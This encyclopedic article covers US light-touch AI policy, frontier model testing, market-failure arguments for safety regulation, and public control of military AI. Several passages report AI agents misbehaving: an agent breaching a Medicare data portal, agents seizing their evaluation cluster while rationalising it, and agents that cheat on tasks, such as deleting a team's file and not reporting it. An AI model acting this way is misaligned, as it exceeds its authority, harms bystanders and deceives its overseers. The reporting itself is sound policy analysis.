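# Government roles in military AI and frontier model safety under a light-touch AI policy

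## Light-touch AI policy and the roles a government can play

A light-touch AI policy lets companies develop and sell artificial intelligence without government approval and imposes few duties specific to AI. It relies on competition and general law to deal with bad products and bad conduct. The United States declared such a policy in January 2025, at the start of President Donald Trump's second term. Since then, the government has tested some of the most capable models before their release, set conditions on the models it buys, and pressed its armed forces to adopt AI quickly.

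Much of that activity concerns frontier models and military AI. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, built by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Military AI is AI that armed forces use for any purpose, from logistics to weapons. The two areas overlap because a civilian model with strong skills in hacking or biology may also help someone make or use a weapon.

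### What the term covers

Under a light-touch AI policy, nobody needs approval before building or selling a model, but general laws still apply. A company that uses a chatbot to cheat its customers commits fraud, just as it would if it used a telephone. In the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a set of recommendations to Congress, the White House (2026) proposed that states keep their power to enforce general laws against AI developers and users, including laws on fraud and consumer protection. It also asked for a few new duties specific to AI, such as age checks on services that minors are likely to use.

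Deregulation, the removal of existing rules, is different from a light-touch policy. A country that never wrote any AI rules has a light touch without having deregulated anything, and a government can repeal dozens of minor rules while keeping a licensing requirement that keeps firms out of the market. The United States combined a light touch with deregulation. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended that the federal budget office work with every agency to find and repeal regulations, guidance and agreements that needlessly hinder AI. It also called for a review of investigations that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, had opened under the previous administration.

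Industrial policy is a separate role, in which the state backs particular industries or firms with money, land or diplomacy, and it can work against a light touch. The same Action Plan had the Commerce Department choose industry consortia that the government would help to sell "full-stack" packages of chips, models and software abroad. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) reports that a companion order offered financial support to data centre projects with an electric load above 100 megawatts or $500 million from their main sponsor. Small builders will rarely meet either threshold. The law firm Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) described a plan in which the federal government drives development and expansion as well as regulation. Someone who dislikes this favouritism can still support a light touch, because a rule that no firm needs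 permission treats all firms alike.

### The case its advocates make

The best-known American advocate of light-touch AI policy is Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. He argues for "permissionless innovation", the idea that society does best when innovators need no prior approval. In the R Street Institute interview *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer’s Fight for Technological Freedom*, he contrasted this with the precautionary principle, which he called the "mother, may I" approach to policy.

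Thierer (2025) made the case for light-touch policy in testimony to a House Judiciary subcommittee. The argument starts with the burden of proof, because precautionary regulation treats entrepreneurs as guilty of some future harm until they show otherwise, and the resulting paperwork slows even harmless products. The paperwork also costs small firms proportionally more than large ones, so rules aimed at powerful companies can end up protecting them. Conflicting state rules are especially harmful to AI products, which improve as more people use them. Thierer counted more than 1,000 AI-related bills pending across the country in September 2025.

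His precedent is the internet. In July 1997 the Clinton White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which set out five principles: the private sector should lead, governments should avoid undue restrictions, any necessary laws should be minimal and predictable, policy should respect the internet's decentralised character, and the rules should work across borders. President Clinton told federal agencies to follow these principles. The framework lists licensing requirements among the regulations it aims to prevent, and argues that technology-specific rules would probably be outdated by the time governments enacted them.

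Thierer credits this approach with American leadership in almost every part of computing and digital commerce, and blames regulation for Europe's weakness. The first claim is plausible. The comparison with Europe is weaker evidence than he suggests, because American firms also had a bigger single-language market and far more venture capital, and two continents are too few to separate these causes. The 1997 document was also less hands-off than its reputation. It called for government to ensure competition, protect privacy and prevent fraud. It also warned that the market and self-regulation might not be enough for electronic payments, and that government might have to step in to keep payment systems sound.

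This reasoning relies heavily on competition to restrain firms, since a customer who finds one model unreliable or overpriced can switch to another supplier. In the Action Plan, the White House similarly supported open-weight models, which anyone may download and modify, on the ground that startups could then avoid depending on a single closed provider. *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (Marar, 2026) added that layers of state rules could reduce competition. The reasoning also holds that government is restrained when nobody needs an official's permission, because the official then cannot trade it for favours or political obedience.

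The second half of the argument has an obvious gap, because a government can pressure a company without any licensing power, for instance by using its position as a customer. In March 2026 the administration asked Congress to stop federal officials from coercing AI providers over content. *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, welcomed the request but called it ironic, because only weeks earlier the administration had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute with the company.

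Advocates also allow an exception. The R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* describes Thierer's rule that experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, while targeted law deals with specific abuses. The exception, which hardly matters for most software, matters a great deal for frontier models because somebody has to test them to find out whether they pose such a threat. Thierer accepts this. He told the subcommittee that federal standards bodies should oversee the safety and security of frontier models, and that Congress could give them more authority and money to do it. He objects to state rules on how companies develop models, but would let states continue to police harmful uses after the fact.

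### The capacities in which a government acts

A government can take part in AI as a rule-maker, a standard-setter, a tester, a buyer, a user of force, a holder of secrets or an enforcer after harm occurs. Only the rule-maker and enforcer roles directly constrain a developer who wants nothing from the state.

Colorado acted as a rule-maker in 2024, when it passed a law requiring reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in high-risk AI systems. A company covered by such a law can avoid it only by staying out of the market. Licensing goes further by making an activity unlawful until the government approves it. The FTC acts as an enforcer. Federal law prohibits deceptive business practices, so the agency may take a company to court for lying about what its model can do, but the company does not need approval before selling the model. Light-touch policy depends heavily on this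 kind of enforcement.

A government can set standards without legally requiring companies to follow them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, wrote a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework to help organisations handle the dangers of AI systems.

The main US tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit inside NIST. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured and renamed it in June 2025. It runs unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and companies take part voluntarily. In May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for evaluation before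 deployment.

CAISI has since changed its name again. In late September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", though TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* (2026) noted that the new term had the same legal definition as the old one. The unit's website now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, with much the same tasks. It formally answers to the director of NIST, but an Associated Press report carried in November by PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), said its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office as well, which raised concerns about its independence.

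Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the institute has the largest testing team of any government-backed AI body and has helped companies fix vulnerabilities before their systems are widely used.

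As a buyer, a government sets terms only for developers that want to sell to it. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order did not require developers without federal customers to change their models.

The Pentagon, the US Department of Defense (which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025), is both a buyer and a user of force. Its decision about the conditions under which an officer may launch a weapon that picks its own targets binds the officer, but does not apply to a company that sells scheduling software to hospitals.

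The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, is an example of a government agency whose role depends on holding secrets. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the NSA and several other agencies are to develop classified benchmarks for advanced hacking ability, as CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reported. An agency that knows how foreign hackers operate can design tests that no company could write. This knowledge does not give it the power to block a release, and the order expressly disclaims any licensing scheme.

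These capacities are hard to separate in practice. Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, an analysis by a Washington law firm, pointed out that CAISI cannot issue regulations but that its findings could prompt other agencies to do so. The White House had already written in the Action Plan that regulators should over time explore using evaluations when they apply existing law. A test that a company takes voluntarily may therefore supply the evidence for a rule that later binds the company.

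### The US documents from January 2025 to March 2026

Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed the order that writers often credit with the revocation, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He told his advisers to review agencies' actions under the Biden order and identify any that impeded American AI dominance, so that agencies could suspend, revise or rescind them. He also gave the advisers 180 days to write an action plan, with the national security adviser as one of the three officials in charge. The order lists national security as one of the purposes of AI dominance, but it has no provision on weapons or on testing frontier models.

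The Action Plan of 23 July 2025 supplied details missing from the January order. It sought to free the private sector from "bureaucratic red tape" and held that whether to release a model openly was fundamentally the developer's decision. It also gave CAISI the lead in evaluating frontier systems, in partnership with their developers, for risks in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The plan's rationale was that American models were ahead, so dangers found in them would indicate what foreign adversaries would soon have. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* counts seventeen tasks that the plan assigned to the center.

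For the Pentagon, the plan proposed a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems, and agreements with cloud companies to secure priority access to computing power in a national emergency. It also proposed a research programme on interpretability, the study of how models arrive at their outputs, because unpredictable systems are hard to use where lives are at stake. The plan abandoned voluntary measures in one area, synthetic DNA. It proposed requiring every institution with federal research funding to order only from suppliers that screen sequences and customers, and enforcing this rather than relying on institutions to vouch for themselves.

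In December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He declared a "minimally burdensome" national policy and directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge conflicting state laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with onerous AI laws. The order did not cancel any state law by itself, as Mondaq's *Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape The AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) explained, though its likely targets included the frontier safety laws of California and New York. It does not address defence or frontier testing, but it instructs the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. If the commission adopted one, developers would have a new federal duty, even though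 the order is meant to prevent excessive regulation.

In the legislative framework that followed on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI, and to rely on existing sector-specific agencies and industry-led standards. States would lose the power to regulate AI development, partly because of its implications for foreign policy and national security. The framework's only recommendation on frontier models is that Congress should make sure that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand what the models can do, and that they plan for any concerns in consultation with developers. The framework does not address how the armed forces should use AI.

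Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the document was non-binding and that frontier risks were not a major focus. They also took this document as a sign that the administration would prefer Congress to bar states from regulating AI development without regulating it federally either. Not every Republican agreed with that approach, and a bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, which Steptoe compared with the framework, would put a legal duty of care on chatbot developers and require audits for bias.

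By late May, the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026) had accused the White House of abandoning its light-touch stance within a couple of months, and reported that some officials wanted to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs. The accusation is only half right, because government evaluation of frontier models had been part of the policy since July 2025. A requirement for government approval before sale would have been new and would have ended the light touch as defined above, but the administration has so far not imposed one. On 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), administration officials and AI company leaders agreed on deadlines for hiring outside safety auditors and for three other goals under a non-binding accord.

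## Why competition may not produce enough frontier safety

A light-touch policy relies mainly on customers and courts to keep AI companies careful. People who doubt that this is enough for frontier models tend to give four reasons. Some of the harm falls on people who are not customers. A court cannot collect more than a company owns. Companies that fear losing to a rival cut precautions. Safety knowledge helps every developer, so each one pays for too little of it. The doubters conclude that government action would improve on the result, but that conclusion needs its own defence, because a market can fail badly in a way that no actual government would fix.

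### Harm to people outside the sale

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so the price does not reflect it. A business that buys an unreliable coding assistant can complain, cancel or sue. But if a criminal uses the assistant to steal a hospital's records, the theft harms patients who had no part in the sale, and its price does not reflect what they would have paid to prevent the theft.

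In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most from May or June. In the best-known incident, which involved the model-hosting company Hugging Face, agents OpenAI was testing took over the computing cluster running their evaluation. Their reasoning log, quoted in Social Europe's *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, includes a statement that attacking outside infrastructure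 was beyond the task, followed by an appeal to other agents' conduct as a reason to continue.

These cases confirm that harm can reach people who bought nothing. They don't show how often it does, because OpenAI chose what to publish and the cases come without a count of all the tasks its agents ran. A rival that published nothing would look safer even if it were not. The three-month gap in the Medicare case is more relevant to market incentives, because customers cannot punish a company for an incident they have not heard of.

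One objection is that AI also benefits outsiders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave an example in a reply to a critic, reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but offered them only to selected partners, for cyberdefence, until June. Many companies used that time to secure their systems, which made their own customers safer without those customers paying Anthropic anything. If such benefits outweigh the harms, society may be getting too little AI, and rules that slow all of it would make things worse. The counterargument is that a precaution that takes little effort and preserves most of the benefits is worth taking, however large those benefits are. This supports better monitoring of agents, but it is a weaker argument for a long delay, which postpones the benefits along with the harms.

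### What liability cannot reach

Liability is the usual light-touch answer to externalities, because a company that must pay for the harm it does to outsiders counts that harm as its own cost. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed that this reasoning fails when a party is judgment proof, meaning that it cannot pay in full what a court awards. Such a party treats any liability above its assets as equal to its assets, so someone with $30,000 regards a $100,000 liability as a $30,000 one.

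In Shavell's model, *x* is the cost of care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident given that care, and *L* the loss if one happens. The socially best level of care minimises *x + p(x)L*. A firm with assets *y* below *L*, if it is indifferent to risk and liable for every accident it causes, instead minimises *x + p(x)y*, so it takes less care the smaller its assets are.

A developer's financial incentive to take a precaution can be much smaller than the benefit to society. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model could cause $500 billion of harm, its developer is worth $20 billion, and a $1 billion precaution would cut the chance of the harm from 1% to 0.2%. Expected harm would fall by $4 billion, from $5 billion to $1 billion. But the developer can lose at most $20 billion, so its expected liability would fall by only $0.16 billion, from $0.2 billion to $0.04 billion. That is less than the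 precaution costs, so on financial grounds alone the developer would skip it.

The choice between negligence and strict liability makes little difference here. Under negligence, a firm that takes proper care owes nothing, so the precaution would save this developer the whole $0.2 billion, but that is still far less than the precaution costs. Shavell found that negligence gives firms a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability, under which they pay whether or not they were careful. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found the opposite when care costs money, as AI safety work does.

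Liability has more force against today's leading developers than the invented case suggests, because they are rich. There, a developer worth more than $125 billion would buy the precaution under strict liability, because 0.8% of $125 billion is $1 billion. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, wrote that Anthropic's planned share listing could be the largest in history, and Google's parent company is richer still. But much of an AI company's market value reflects expected future profits, and a catastrophe would destroy many of them before a court could collect. The problem also grows as dangerous capabilities become cheaper to build, because poorer firms can then cause the same harm.

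Insurance could close the gap. At a fair price, a policy covering the full $500 billion would cost the invented firm $5 billion without the precaution and $1 billion with it. If the insurer could check for the precaution, the firm would save $4 billion on its premium by spending $1 billion on the precaution. But the firm would not buy such a policy voluntarily, because 96% of the premium would cover losses it could never have paid itself. Even this solution would therefore need the government to require the purchase.

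Compulsory insurance can also backfire. If the insurer cannot observe how careful a firm is, the premium does not depend on care, and a fully insured firm has no financial reason to be careful. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) draws the same distinction between observable and unobservable care, and warns that such requirements can shut out firms that should be in the business but have few assets. Frontier AI looks like a hard case for insurers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that many of the relevant safety details are confidential and take expertise to interpret. It also urges governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. Those requests suggest that at least some insurers are not yet confident they can price the risk, and it is doubtful that any group of them would cover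 a $500 billion loss.

### Rivals who fear losing

A developer that wants to be careful may still cut corners because it expects a less careful rival to get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this problem.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c − s* wins, so added safety slows a team by an equal amount. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A rival's success is worth *1 − e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as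 bad as a disaster. When *μ* is high, capability affects who wins much more than skimping on safety does.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε/μ*, and taking the win from a rival is worth *s × e*. But it also adds a disaster risk of *ε* in the *1/n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The expected gain and loss balance when *s = μ/(en)*, with *s* capped at 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety.

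More information usually raises the chance of disaster. When every team knows every capability, the strongest team wins and sets its safety level to its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, again capped at 1. A leader with a close rival therefore takes few precautions, fewer than it would have taken without knowing how close the rival was. The table gives the chance of disaster from the paper's formulas for a few chosen values.

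| Setting | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. In the last row, where enmity is moderate and cutting corners brings a large advantage, full openness is safer than private knowledge. So the model does not support secrecy in general, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements require.

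Critics can fairly say that the race model's conclusion depends mostly on its assumptions. The model has a single winner and no customers, courts or regulators, and safety always slows a team down. In the real market, several companies sell AI systems of similar quality, and some safety work improves the product. The race argument can still hold without the strict assumptions, as long as some precautions take time and being ahead brings some advantage.

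Anthropic's conduct in 2026 is mixed evidence on whether competition weakens safety. On 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to improve AI capabilities more slowly. Two months later, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that the company was speeding up. Chan and Huamani reported that its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR thought that help from AI explained much of the change. A company caught in a race would behave like this. But most of the acceleration came before Amodei's appeal, and a company can move faster without dropping precautions.

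The delay to Mythos is evidence to the contrary. Amodei said Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months, which is more than the simple race model would predict. This is the company's own account of its motives, though thezvi, often a critic, agreed that the steps Amodei listed involved sacrifice. But David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and wrote that the companies were not being nearly careful enough, according to thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Robinson put more weight on culture than on particular rules, so his testimony is better evidence of a safety problem than of the need for any one law.

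### Companies' own safety frameworks

Leading developers publish frontier safety policies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes these as commitments to measures that apply once a model crosses a dangerous-capability threshold. If every rival made and kept the same commitments, none would lose ground by being careful.

A company finds it harder to keep a safety promise that its rivals have not made. One criticism Amodei answered was that the third version of Anthropic's policy had abandoned earlier commitments to slow down or stop, whatever rivals did, if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. He defended the change as necessary flexibility. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the new text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change it at any time.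 The policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it wants every developer to be required to do. This fits the race argument well, because Anthropic thinks the industry needs some precautions that the company will not promise to take alone.

State law has started to make these promises binding. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows 72 hours to report safety incidents. Companies still write much of the content of their frameworks, so a cautious developer may commit itself to stricter rules than a careless one.

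### Safety knowledge as a public good

Much safety knowledge is a public good, meaning that many people can use it at once and it is hard to withhold from those who did not pay for it. If one developer finds a reliable way to detect a model's deceptive reports about its work, that developer pays for the research, but every other developer can use the method. Each company therefore has a reason to do less of this research than would be best for all of them together.

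Yet companies do publish safety research. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three ways of testing whether models behave as intended and the weaknesses of each. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the dangers of AI agents working inside the companies. Publishing can help companies attract staff and reassure customers, and it may lower the chance that one firm's accident leads to regulation of them all. But it is hard to tell whether companies supply enough safety knowledge, because nobody has a good measure of the right amount.

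In its assessment of Anthropic's speed, METR disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could accelerate other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said that the material was commercially sensitive and risked giving rivals a roadmap for going faster, but accepted that redacting it made METR's work harder to check. Both reasons are plausible, and they complicate the public-good argument because the same facts can help outsiders judge a risk and help competitors increase it. Even the published headline could make rivals hurry, if Armstrong and colleagues are right about information.

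METR relies on donations and accepts no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it access and computing credits. This keeps it more independent, but it also means that donors, rather than the customers who benefit, pay for much of the scrutiny.

### Reputation and customer demand

A company with a reputation to protect may invite scrutiny that no law requires. Anthropic did so with its August 2026 report on the risks of its models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's case that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophe by acting against human intentions. The reviewers, from METR, worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

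The METR reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or training. But they judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Another METR review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

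Reputational pressure thus led to a critical outside opinion being made public, which is a point in the market's favour, but it did not lead the company to produce adequate evidence. Reassurance based on limited capabilities also weakens as those capabilities improve. And one company that volunteered for outside review is weak evidence about developers that don't.

Customers can compare companies only if somebody publishes comparable numbers. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a shared storage area. A cheating agent deleted a large file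 that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. These results show that a commercial developer can largely suppress cheating on these tests without being legally required to, but that the market has not yet driven out models that cheat in more than half of runs. Rates also vary within a single company. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, so buyers cannot reliably judge a model by its developer.

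Cheating rates also depend on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, at 11%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Opus 5.5's rate on Gray Swan's test was 4.1%. OpenAI ranks first on Gray Swan's list but is not in the top two on CheatBench. Grok is near the bottom of both lists. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models cheated when Britain's AI Security Institute tested them on hacking tasks in July.

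Pressure to improve a published score can also backfire. Christiano (2026), a former head of safety at the US government's testing centre, argued in the lecture series *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that penalising models for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which stops developers from training on the exact questions but does not solve this problem.

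Competition is more likely to discourage cheating, which harms the customer who wanted the work done, than to produce safeguards against misuse, which mostly protect people who aren't customers. Customers may even prefer weaker safeguards. Amodei said that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons block enough legitimate research that biologists joke about them, and that competitors sometimes advertise their looser rules. He has an interest in presenting his company as the careful one, but the incentive he describes fits the externality argument. Anthropic has kept the filters despite this pressure.

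### Enforcement after harm

In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a probe, begun that summer, into possible consumer-protection violations. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the probe could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

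The probe is the best recent support for relying on existing law, because it could affect product design before any court has ruled. But an investigation does not establish a violation, and this one does not yet show that the law covers the harms that matter most. Consumer-protection law is much better suited to a company that misleads its users about safety than to one whose model helps someone attack a power grid.

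A more basic limit is that enforcement comes after the harm. This works well for small, repeated injuries, because companies learn from early cases what later ones will cost them. With a single very large harm, the first case may be the catastrophe, and a fine, like damages, can't collect more than the company has. Shavell suggested that prison could deter people with too few assets to be deterred by financial penalties, but noted that criminal punishment is also costly for society.

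### Whether public action would do better

Direct regulation avoids the problem of limited assets because a firm must take the precaution before it may operate. In the invented case, the government could require the $1 billion precaution. Shavell pointed out that the success of such a rule depends on the regulator's ability to write it well. Even a firm that complies may build models that are not worth their risk, because the model in this case costs the firm $1.04 billion, including expected liability, but costs society $2 billion.

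In a race, a rule that binds all competitors has the further advantage that no company falls behind by obeying it, which may be why some developers ask for one. Amodei said he argued in June that the government should have the power to block model releases. A leading firm may also want such rules because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. A national rule also doesn't bind foreign competitors. If it slows only the careful countries, it could narrow their lead, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model a narrower lead makes the leader less careful.

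Many critics of regulation accept that markets underprovide safety but argue that officials would do worse, because they know less than the companies and face political pressure. Private auditors are one way to meet that objection. Brundage and colleagues favour them partly so that society does not have to rely entirely on government for expertise and speed. They also want policymakers to create a body to oversee the auditors, with standards that need final government approval.

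## Why governments do not leave weapons to the market

The externality argument would be much weaker if AI companies could pay for all the harm they caused. The case for public control of weapons doesn't depend on whether firms can pay, because a firm that could compensate every victim would still have no right to bomb a city. Five separate arguments support public control of weapons. They don't all justify the same kind of control, and some hardly apply to civilian AI models.

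### Five arguments for public control

In *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1919) defined the state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Other people and institutions may use force only as far as the state permits. If people are safer under one such authority than among rival armed groups, the state should decide who may use weapons. Weber was describing states rather than defending them, so his definition does not show that people are safer this way. People living under a murderous government may well reject that claim.

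International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, makes a state strictly responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's online casebook. *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), the UN International Law Commission's statement of the general rules, applies this responsibility even when soldiers exceed their authority or disobey instructions, and requires the state to make full reparation. Because the state must answer for how its forces use weapons, it must control that use and understand the weapons well enough to foresee what they will do.

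Hiring a company does not reliably remove this responsibility. According to *Responsibility and Reparation (Rules 149–150)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012), a state is also responsible for people it empowers to exercise governmental authority and for groups that act on its instructions. But outsourcing can make a state's responsibility unclear. The legal scholar Maddocks gives the example of contractors who abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. They were personally liable under criminal law, but it remained an open question whether the state that hired them was responsible.

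The argument from democratic accountability is narrower because it applies only where citizens can remove their rulers. Killing in the citizens' name needs the approval of someone they can dismiss. Company directors answer to shareholders, and machines cannot be held accountable, so decisions to kill belong with officials under elected leaders. Weber wrote that a political leader bears a personal responsibility that he cannot transfer. Voters learn little about secret operations, so accountability requires disclosure as well as government command.

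One argument is that light-touch policy relies on many customers to decide what is worth making and how reliable it must be, and the weapons market lacks them. A missile maker usually has one lawful customer at home, its own government, and needs that government's approval to sell abroad, so the government has to make those decisions. This argument partly depends on the state's monopoly of force, which explains why there are so few lawful buyers. It hardly applies to general-purpose AI models, which have a huge civilian market.

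The last argument is about proliferation, the spread of weapons to hostile states and groups. Some buyers would use a weapon against the seller's own country or civilians. The threat of a lawsuit will not deter them, and the seller usually cannot take the weapon back, so the state should decide who may receive it. In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues applied this reasoning to AI in the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. They warned that terrorists or hostile governments could one day use advanced models to cause widespread harm, and proposed a Commerce Department office to review the most capable models before deployment, including open-source release. The bill's findings were based on official warnings and testimony rather than past attacks, and it lapsed when that Congress ended.

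Proliferation is the closest of the five to the externality argument, because bystanders suffer the harm. But it needs a different remedy, because damages or a tax can make a firm account for the cost of an accident, while no price makes it acceptable to sell a missile to an enemy.

| Argument | Control of use | Control of production | Control of sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly of force | Strong | Weak, unless makers could arm themselves | Strong for buyers inside the country |
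| State responsibility | Strong for the state's own forces | Limited to specifications and testing | Weak |
| Democratic accountability | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| State as buyer | Weak | Strong, through contracts | Weak |
| Proliferation | Weak, because hostile users ignore the rules | Strong only where theft or copying is likely | Strong |

None of these arguments by itself requires the state to own the factories, and in the United States private companies make most weapons under government contracts.

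### Autonomous weapons, military AI and civilian models

People use "AI weapons" for things that need different treatment. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The ICRC uses almost the same definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) and points out that such a weapon need not contain AI. A landmine qualifies, because its sensor sets off the explosion without anyone choosing the victim. So do some ship defences that shoot down incoming missiles, usually supervised by an operator who can intervene.

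The arguments from responsibility and accountability apply fully to autonomous weapons. Someone who activates one does not know exactly what it will strike, or when. The ICRC therefore argues that commanders must make sure in advance that every possible strike would be lawful, and that they cannot delegate this judgment to a machine. States that have joined a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also review the legality of new weapons. The United States has not ratified the protocol, though the Pentagon has its own directive on autonomous weapons. In the ICRC's view, a weapon needs another review if machine learning changes how it selects or attacks targets.

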